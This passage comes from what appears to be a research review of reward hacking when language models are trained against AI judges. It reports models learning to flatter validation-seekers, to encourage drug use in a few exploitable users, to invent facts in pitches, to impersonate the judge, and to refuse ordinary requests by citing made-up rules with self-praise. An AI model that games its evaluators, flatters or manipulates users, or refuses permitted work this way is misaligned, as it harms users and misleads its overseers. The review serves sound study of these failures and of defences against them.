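In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, either in the agent's instructions or in the user's first message. The agents then learned to adjust how often they agreed to suit that goal. When a poster's stated goal was validation, they endorsed at least 96% of posts, whether or not the poster was at fault. Under other goals, they endorsed at-fault posters 5 to 33 percentage points less often than before training.

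The same division appears in the invented example. If the agent can see the user's goal, its endorsement rate rises to 70% for at-fault validation-seekers and stays at 34% for everyone else. Validation-seekers are 24.6% of users, so the overall rate is 43%, the same as when goals were hidden. In this example, knowing the goal changes who gets flattered but doesn't reduce the total amount of flattery.

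Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a more dangerous form of targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B on simulated users' approval in therapy-like conversations. Some users approved when the agent encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use, and their background descriptions hinted at this. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the agent learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

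Users seldom say that they want validation, so a developer might try to infer it. To make replies more empathetic, *Echo-N1* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer a user's preferences from the conversation, because a reply that one person finds friendly may seem intrusive to another. This makes sense for tone, but when the question is who was at fault, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate inference would make the agent more selective about whom it flatters without making it more honest with people who want flattery.

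### Released models and the tests that miss the change

Zhang and colleagues also tested published models that other groups had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did, according to both judges. The endorsement rate rose by only 3 to 6 points for the RLVER model trained with GRPO, but went from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. The researchers had predicted a rise in two particular models before the test, and only one clearly showed it. The published models differ from their bases in data, reward and algorithm, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the users.

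Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. After training, the Qwen agents in Zhang and colleagues' study endorsed posters who were at fault 6 to 25 points more often, but stayed within about 4 points of the starting model on SycophancyEval, a common test of agreement with users' mistakes. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence, were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers.

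A third benchmark, ELEPHANT, supplied the Reddit posts and has its own measure of validation. That measure didn't rise either, because it counts most warm replies as validating, even when they say the poster is at fault. To detect a lower threshold for agreeing with posters, a test has to separate posters who are at fault from those who aren't and check whether each reply blames the poster.

### Audiences that can't check the facts

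Evaluators can reward invented details as well as agreement. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for simulated audiences. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. The models then learned to imitate the winning messages and, in one version, also to predict what the audience had thought of both. The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or news articles behind them, so an invented detail could win votes with no risk of being caught.

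GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows how often it found them before and after training that included the audience's thoughts.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
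| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the changes are tiny. El and Zou report a 14% increase in misrepresentation for Llama, which is about three more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose more, from about 17 posts to 49. One of these posts changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. One sales pitch mentioned a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description.

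As with the validation-seekers, what the models learned to say depended on who was in the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members only by age, sex, education, income and similar facts, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average. Campaign disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose in only one of four comparisons.

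Human buyers also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This was almost exactly the advantage measured in simulation, so the gain was not specific to GPT-4o mini. But the participants were choosing the description that made them more likely to buy, so their preference doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

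## Does a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, prevent the drift?

If a judge overvalues courtesy or length, the obvious remedies are to use a more capable model as the judge or to combine the scores of several judges. Testing these remedies requires a true score to compare with the judge's, and for conversations only human ratings come close to one. Most controlled tests therefore use mathematics, where a program can check the answer, or single replies to a user, where a much larger model's score is treated as the true one. In these tests, better judges usually delayed reward hacking or made it milder, and panels helped less than their size would suggest.

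### Larger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. The table gives the results for the 0.5B model, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a correct solution above a wrong one, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. The fooled fraction is

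h = (F − F<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − F<sub>0</sub>)

where F is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts late in training and F<sub>0</sub> is the share it accepted at the start. It is 0 if the judge makes no more such mistakes than before and 1 if it accepts everything.

| Judge | AUC | Solutions accepted, before → after | Accuracy after training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
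| Qwen 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across all 12 policy-judge pairs, the fooled fraction fell as AUC rose, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But size alone is a poor guide, because the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.37 to 0.85. Even the best judge, Qwen 7B, came to accept about half of all wrong solutions. In one of them, the policy correctly set up the sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures but got 31 instead of 41.

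No pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Such short training may be unable to teach these models anything, so Wang repeated it with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B model then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the 0.5B model's gain of 2.2 points was compatible with zero. The best example of reward hacking is therefore the 1.5B model with the Qwen 3B judge, where acceptance rose from 69% to 90% while accuracy went from 61% to 59%. For the 0.5B model, flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judges, but the large losses are better evidence, since it ended at 32% accuracy when the reward was correct answers and at 9% with the weakest Qwen judge.

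A policy can learn to fool a judge six times its size. Wang compared a 0.5B policy under a 3B judge with a 1.5B policy under a 7B judge. The 3B judge was larger relative to its policy, yet its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied the opposite case, a judge weaker than the policy. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking began sooner.

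Adding a critic, a copy of the policy that argued against each solution before the judge decided, raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept it from collapsing. But in early trials, the critic won almost every case by writing long critiques, which the judge favored, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues warn that subjective tasks may be harder, because the judge has no firm facts to help it tell a sound argument from a flattering one.

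### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it reason longer, rather than make it larger. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using single answers to a wide range of requests. They used scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the ground truth and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b.

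With judges that scored without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking, with the training judge's scores approaching the maximum while the large model's scores fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed this and raised the large model's peak score. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores kept rising, but the answers themselves show that this wasn't success.

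The policies had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy did this in all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected. It refused, for instance, to write a short essay on personal habits. The large model still approved such outputs after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 also approved them as the judge in a public creative-writing benchmark, where the policy beat its reference opponent about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. This shows that a small policy can mislead much larger judges it never trained against. Both judges come from OpenAI, however, so the result may not hold for every judge.

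Tests on ordinary answers did not predict how the judges would perform in training. An 8B reasoning judge agreed with the large model at 0.893, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A 14B judge that scored without reasoning first, using a rubric the large model had written, agreed at 0.897. Policies trained with the 14B judge ended up with low scores from the large model, while those trained with the 8B judge got high scores through tricks. Reasoning judges that had not been trained on the large model's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, as the 14B judge did. A plausible explanation is that the 8B judge picked up the large model's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, so tricks that worked on the small judge also worked on the large model.

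### Why judges with shared preferences fail together

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own answers to grade-school math problems, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The model had to answer with little reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded correctness instead, acceptance did not rise faster than accuracy.

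The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only accepting wrong answers widens it. At 20% accuracy, the largest possible gap is about 80 points, and the model reached 73.5. In a version that allowed normal reasoning, accuracy was 84% and the gap was 8.6 points. The 73.5-point gap is close to a worst case, but an agent learning a task it mostly fails is in a similar position.

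Zhou then showed the same answers to judges from two other model families and formed a strict panel, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The last row of the table is the product of the three individual rates, which would be the panel's rate if the judges erred independently.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
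| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Panel, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

These figures come from one training run, and the panel's average over three runs was worse, at 65%. Before training, the panel accepted nearly twice as many errors as independent judges would have. After training, most of the failure occurred because the policy had become more convincing to each judge separately, including two that were not used in training. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would still have accepted 47% of the errors.

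Zhou explains this with a shared signal s, which measures how plausible a wrong answer looks. If judge *i* accepts such an answer with probability q<sub>i</sub>(s), and each q<sub>i</sub> rises with s, the strict panel's error rate is

E<sub>s</sub>[q<sub>1</sub>(s) · q<sub>2</sub>(s) · q<sub>3</sub>(s)] ≥ F<sub>1</sub> · F<sub>2</sub> · F<sub>3</sub>

where F<sub>i</sub> is judge *i*'s own error rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the wrong answers look plausible. Each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so each has an error rate of 50%. Three independent judges would all accept 12.5% of the errors, but these three accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, they accept 73%. Training on the panel's own verdict doesn't help, because it rewards the policy for raising the signal that all the judges respond to. When Zhou tried it, the panel's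 error rate rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel became easier to fool as well.

For style, a panel would more likely average its members' scores, which cancels the preferences they disagree on and keeps the ones they share. The invented agent from earlier lengthens its utterances by 28.8 words under a judge that adds 0.01 points per word. Its utterances grow by the same amount under three judges that add 0.02, 0.01 and nothing, because the average is still 0.01. If the third judge instead subtracts 0.01, the growth is 19.2 words. A panel can therefore weaken the length bias, which differs between judges, but it can't remove a preference for reassurance that all its members share.

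### What agreement among judges proves

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten small open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 on a standard set of answer pairs, which makes them worth 3.5. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. Adding weaker judges increased the independent information without always improving the verdict. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 judges and was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

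Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges and did no better than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they agreed.

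This weakens the five-judge check that Yu and colleagues used to argue against reward hacking in SOTOPIA. Five judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones if their correlation is 0.21, and to 1.5 if it is 0.56. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the agent merely exploited a quirk of GPT-4o, but the judges could still share a bias toward long, considerate replies.

A gain that disappears under a judge from another model family was probably reward hacking. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a gain is real, because both may accept the same reward-hacked answers. Wang tested a Llama judge on errors that Qwen judges had wrongly accepted. It was hardly more likely to accept the errors that had passed the weakest Qwen judge than ordinary errors, and those that had passed the stronger Qwen judges were only partly effective on it.

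In mathematics, having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, as Zhou did, worked far better than adding judges. A judge told only to recompute the problem accepted 72% of the trained policy's errors, while one that had to write its answer first accepted 1.2%. In a related method, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's response. When this method was used as the reward in training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the judge must be able to solve the problem. In a programming test, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

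### Mistakes in applying a rubric and gaps in the rubric

A judge may credit a response for something it doesn't contain, or apply the rubric correctly and still reward a bad response because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They trained one version with GPT-4o mini as the judge and another with the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

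A criterion that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint counted as a false credit if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. On medical questions, false credits rose from 39% to 65% of new credits during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21% with the strong judge. The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the required point.

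Using the stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. After a model was trained with that judge on medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

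The rubric's weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults. Training raised the share of presence criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered the share for avoiding faults from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the policy gained roughly 13.4 points from the first change and lost 0.2 from the second.

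A better judge still limited the damage. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points on medical questions, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 on scientific ones, compared with 1.65. Language models, not people, rated these answers. Their ratings are more believable than most such ratings because they marked down longer answers, which language models usually favor. The study trained only one model per condition, and it did not rebalance a rubric to confirm that the weights were the cause.

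*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. This may help against answers tailored to particular items. But averaged over many steps, the reduced rubric rewards roughly the same things as the full one, so it can't penalize padding that no criterion mentions.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

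A judge can have many weaknesses that training never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which one a policy would exploit first, using two rates measured before training. These are how often the policy produces a given flaw, p, and how often the judge accepts it, F. With 256 responses per training step, the flaw's *exposure* is 256 · p · F. If a flaw appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about six undeserved rewards per step.

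The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answers to math problems in 36 main runs with seven judges. Such answers were too rare to matter in the original policy (19 in about 175,000 responses), so the researchers planted them in its training data at different rates. Reward hacking occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one the policy produced most often, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. In six further runs, the policy produced one of two planted flaws more often, while the judge accepted the other more often. The flaw the policy produced more often took hold first in all six.

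A more accurate judge can also be easier to exploit, because test accuracy is little guide to flaws that the test doesn't cover. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate on their test set with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the less accurate judge in only one run but the more accurate one in all three, because fine-tuning had left that judge more willing to accept some of the empty answers. Wang found that better judges held up better, but the policies' errors in that study were ordinary wrong solutions, which AUC does measure.

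Exposure is closely related to the covariance that governs drift in the earlier calculation. For a pass-or-fail reward with average acceptance q, the covariance between showing the flaw and getting the reward is exactly

Cov<sub>0</sub>(flaw, reward) = p(F − q)

Lyu and colleagues also tried dividing this quantity by the spread of the rewards. The scaled version identified every winner too, and was slightly better at separating exploited flaws from unexploited ones.

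By the same arithmetic, courtesy might appear early in dialogue training. Suppose that 20% of an agent's replies open with "I completely understand," which adds 0.05 to the reward, while 1% contain an offer that persuades the partner, which adds 0.3. The covariances are 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.008 and 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003. The phrase therefore spreads almost three times as fast at first, even though the offer adds six times as much reward. The offer can still overtake the phrase later if the policy keeps producing such offers. In several of the math runs, the first flaw likewise gave way late in training to one that the judge accepted more often.

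In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in the judge instead of the policy, using open-ended tasks. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, good wishes, self-praise or a particular format. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favored words at about step 116, when they tended to appear in good answers. It began exploiting self-praise only at about step 478, when self-praise tended to appear in bad answers. A bonus for good wishes led to reward hacking in health advice but not in instruction following, perhaps because the policy rarely wished anyone well there. Six of the eight combinations of bonus and task type led to reward hacking.

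These forecasts depend on the training setup. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin reward hacking at very different times under different training recipes. Developers would have to measure the policy's habits and the judge's responses again for each new system, and those measurements would still only show which weakness appears first, not how severe it would become.

### What carries over to conversation

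Better judges probably help in dialogue too. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the tricks that fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. But a judge that catches math errors more reliably isn't necessarily better at judging conversation. The recent frontier models that ranked simulated medical consultations still ranked longer ones higher. A better judge of dialogue is one whose preferences are closer to people's on the features that training changes, and neither size nor mathematical accuracy measures that.

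The argument against relying on panels applies fully to conversation, because it requires only that the judges share a preference. Conversation may even be harder for a panel than arithmetic, where a fourth judge can show that three others accepted a wrong sum by redoing it. A fourth judge that finds Mia's gracious request for the blanket stilted has no similar way to show that the three that admire it are mistaken.

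Gaps in the rubric carry over most directly to a stronger judge. SOTOPIA's rubric doesn't mention length, so it would still give a judge stronger than GPT-4o no basis for marking down a 77-word turn that scored slightly higher on knowledge and relationship.

Two protections found in mathematics are likely to be weaker in conversation. First, a policy that solves nearly every problem gives few wrong answers that a judge could mistake for right ones, but an agent that handles every scene well can still pad its lines. Second, Lyu and colleagues saw reward hacking only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often one of the few responses in its group to earn a reward. Dialogue scores are graded instead of pass-or-fail, so slight differences in warmth or length can matter even in easy scenes. These stylistic habits are also common from the start, so nobody needs to plant them.

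Having the judge commit to an answer first could work only for the factual parts of the score, because there is no single right thing for Mia to say. Before rating anything, the judge could write down who ended up with the blanket, what each character had agreed to, and whether anyone had revealed a secret. That might stop a warm tone from raising the goal score when Mia got nothing. It would not help with the believability or relationship scores, because for those the judge has to assess the wording itself.

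## Can brevity and naturalness be written into the reward?

Nothing in SOTOPIA's rubric would lead a judge to mark down a long turn, but developers can penalize length without changing the judge. They can subtract a penalty for word count or repetition from its score. Such penalties can control the feature they target, but they do much less about habits that add few words or that nobody thought to penalize. The evidence comes from SOTOPIA and from assistants working with simulated users, though most of the research on length uses single answers to questions.

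### Charging for tokens in collaborative dialogue

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work with a user over several turns instead of answering at once. To score a candidate reply, they let the conversation continue for up to two more turns, with GPT-4o mini playing the user, and sampled three such continuations. The reply's reward is the average, over these possible futures, of

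R = S + J − min(λN, 1)

S is success at the task, J is a judge's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tokens the user has to read and write. The penalty per token, λ, was 0.0001 for writing documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so every 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.1 points for documents and 0.5 for code and mathematics.

Each cell in the table gives results for the untrained model, then for the same model with a prompt to ask questions and be concise, then for the trained model.

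| Task | Success | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target text) | 32.2 → 35.0 → 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,180 → 2,000 | 46 → 62 → 92 |
| Code (% of tests passed) | 9.3 → 11.0 → 13.0 | 1,590 → 1,510 → 1,310 | 22 → 34 → 52 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 11.0 → 12.5 → 16.5 | 3,400 → 2,900 → 2,370 | 44 → 46 → 60 |

The trained model used 18 to 30% fewer tokens than the untrained one, while success and interactivity rose. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from the length penalty, because Wu and colleagues didn't train a version that left out only the penalty, and prompting alone achieved part of the reduction. Asking what the user wants can also shorten a conversation by preventing a wrong first attempt. In one coding example, the untrained model stripped common words from a text without asking first, and the simulated user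 had to correct it. The penalty is also capped at 1 point, which a math conversation reaches at 2,000 tokens. The average math conversation was longer than that even after training, so extra words late in the conversation didn't increase the penalty.

The length penalty for asking a question was small compared with the possible gain in reward. The judge's instructions reserve the top interactivity rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions." A 20-token question lowers the reward by 0.01 points in code or math, while moving up one level on the judge's three-level scale raises it by about 0.5 if the levels are evenly spaced.

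The study tested the coding version on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous, though it didn't count questions per conversation. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. In the signal-detection terms used earlier for flattery, discrimination d′ rose from 0.32 to 0.66, meaning the model became better at spotting ambiguity. The criterion c fell from 1.14 to 0.26, meaning it also became much readier to ask, even when the question was clear.

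In a user study, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time participants spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

A separate penalty for questions could discourage unnecessary ones. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) penalizes an assistant for each clarifying question and for the words in its final answer. If the penalty for a question is α and the question raises expected accuracy by δ, asking increases the expected reward only when δ is larger than α. This works well when the correct answers are known. In a SOTOPIA scene, δ would have to come from the judge, so a question that merely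 sounded considerate could still raise the score by more than α.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) penalizes the number of turns as well as the length of messages, and *CollabBench* (2026) combines efficiency rewards with affective ones in cooperative games with simulated teammates.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, kept the reward fixed and changed the simulated user. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on the average score of two language-model judges. With an ordinary model prompted to play the user, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant in only 50.6% of comparisons. With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant in 58.1%. Some apparent faults in the reward may therefore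 come from an unrealistic simulated user. Even with the more realistic simulator, some participants found the assistant's responses too long or too literary.

### Penalizing repetition

An agent can keep every turn short and still say the same thing each time. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* penalizes this directly in SOTOPIA. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first writes a private strategy and then the utterance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates the character's progress toward the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the utterance. If the rating starts at s and changes by g, the goal reward is

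r<sub>goal</sub> = ½ · [1 + g/(10 − s)] if g ≥ 0

r<sub>goal</sub> = ½ · [1 + g/s] if g < 0

If a line moves Mia from 4 to 7, it earns ½ · (1 + 3/6) = 0.75. A line that changes nothing earns 0.5. The method then multiplies this reward by

r<sub>rep</sub> = 1 − overlap

where the overlap measures how many two-word sequences the line shares with the same speaker's previous line. A word-for-word repeat earns nothing. Unlike OMAR's turn filter, which relied on GPT-5 to spot bad turns, this term is a simple count that no judge's taste can distort.

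The method also deals with near-ties. The judge's goal ratings varied even when the researchers made trivial edits to a dialogue, such as adding a space or replacing one word, with variances of up to 0.6. So if the goal ratings of eight candidate lines have a variance of 0.3 or less, the reward is based instead on how well each line follows the strategy. This makes GRPO less likely to magnify meaningless differences in the goal score, but Claude also rates how well a line follows the strategy, and those ratings may have their own biases.

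Removing the repetition term hardly changed GPT-4o's scores for goals (7.63 to 7.59) and relationship (3.40 to 3.37), but the overall score fell from 3.69 to 3.53. The overall score averages seven dimensions, so their combined score fell by about 1.1 points, nearly all of it on the other five. Someone tracking only the goal score would have seen almost none of this decline.

In the published example, two colleagues, Naomi and Donovan, plan a team event. Without the repetition term, they spend the last six turns exchanging the same two messages about how much they look forward to the meeting. With the term, the conversation improves, and they agree on a poll and an agenda. They still repeat themselves, though less literally. Thirteen of the 20 turns contain thanks, and after Donovan has twice promised to send out the poll, Naomi promises to send it too.

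A short calculation shows why the term misses this. Suppose two consecutive 40-word messages from Naomi share only the phrase "thanks again for your." They have three of their 39 two-word sequences in common, so the penalty takes away just under 8% of the reward. If both messages had 60 words, it would take away about 5%. Padding the messages with new words therefore reduces the penalty for repeating a courtesy.

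### Correcting for length by regression

In evaluation, researchers have long removed the effect of length statistically. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2024, estimates which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does something similar with scores. It first expresses each answer's reward and length in standard deviations from the starting model's average for the same prompt. It then fits a straight line to the trained model's answers,

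reward = k · length + b

and subtracts k · length from each reward before converting it back to the original scale. What remains has no linear relation to length.

A regression like this would help to interpret Yu and colleagues' results in SOTOPIA. Their full reward gained 0.60 points over the goal-only reward in GPT-4o's goal scores, and length alone could account for the whole gain if the slope were about 0.024 points per word (0.60/24.7). But the regression can't show why longer turns score higher. If they contain better offers, correcting for length also removes credit for those offers.

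Developers can build the same idea into the reward by using debiased reward models, which aim to score quality independently of length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its model's scores correlated less with length than those of the other methods it compared, but the correlation was still 0.468.

A low correlation between reward and length can also be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length separately for short and long answers. Across all answers in one benchmark, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original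 length bias. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlations within each prompt are the ones that matter in GRPO training.

Correcting a reward's bias toward short responses can also make responses too long. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), training on the uncorrected reward made responses 35% shorter. Three increasing strengths of correction changed length by −4%, +13% and +34%. The full correction gave the highest peak accuracy, although the weakest changed length the least.

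*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) had more success by rescaling rewards for length within each GRPO group. Ordinary training doubled the average response length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a benchmark of difficult user requests still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is good evidence that training can raise such scores without lengthening responses, at least for single answers.

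### Why a length charge misses politeness

The invented agent from earlier averages 40 words per utterance, with a standard deviation of 12, and trains with β = 0.05. Its judge adds 0.01 points per word. Suppose the judge also adds 0.05 points for opening with "I completely understand," which the agent does in 20% of its replies before training. The opening adds three words to the reply, so without a length penalty it raises the score by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 points.

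A penalty of c per word changes the average length of the rest of the utterance by (0.01 − c) · 144/0.05 words and multiplies the odds of the opening by exp[(0.08 − 3c)/0.05].

| Charge per word | Average length without the opening | Replies with the opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 words | 55% |
| 0.01 | 40 words | 40% |
| 0.0267 | −8 words | 20% |

A penalty of 0.01 per word exactly cancels the length bias, including the 0.03 points that the opening earned for its length. The opening still earns 0.05 points for politeness, so it becomes twice as common as before training. Getting it back to 20% with the word penalty alone would take a rate so high that the formula gives a negative length, which in practice means the agent would say almost nothing.

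### Does the exploit move to something else?

An objection to any such correction is that the policy will simply exploit another feature. When Gandhi and colleagues added a length reward, for instance, other tricks appeared. In the table, though, charging for length made the polite opening less common, from 55% to 40%. The earlier covariance formula shows when the opposite happens. Under weak optimization, a charge of c per word changes the average of any trait g by about

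−c · Cov<sub>0</sub>(g, L)/β

So the charge suppresses traits that go with long replies, encourages traits that go with short ones, and leaves unrelated traits alone.

Short replies tend to sound more confident because expressing doubt takes words. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty reduced answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the decline.

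Flattery could be another such trait. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies to Reddit posters whom the community had found at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, since pointing out a fault takes a sentence or two. A length penalty larger than the judge's length bias could therefore favor endorsement. But in their training experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

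They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. The same reward and correction can affect starting models differently, because those models differ in which features occur together. Developers therefore have to examine what the trained agent says, including features they didn't penalize. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out such a shift.

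Another approach is to keep adding penalties during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to counsel patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and could propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checked every reply for the listed faults, and each fault it found lowered the reply's score by 0.5 points.

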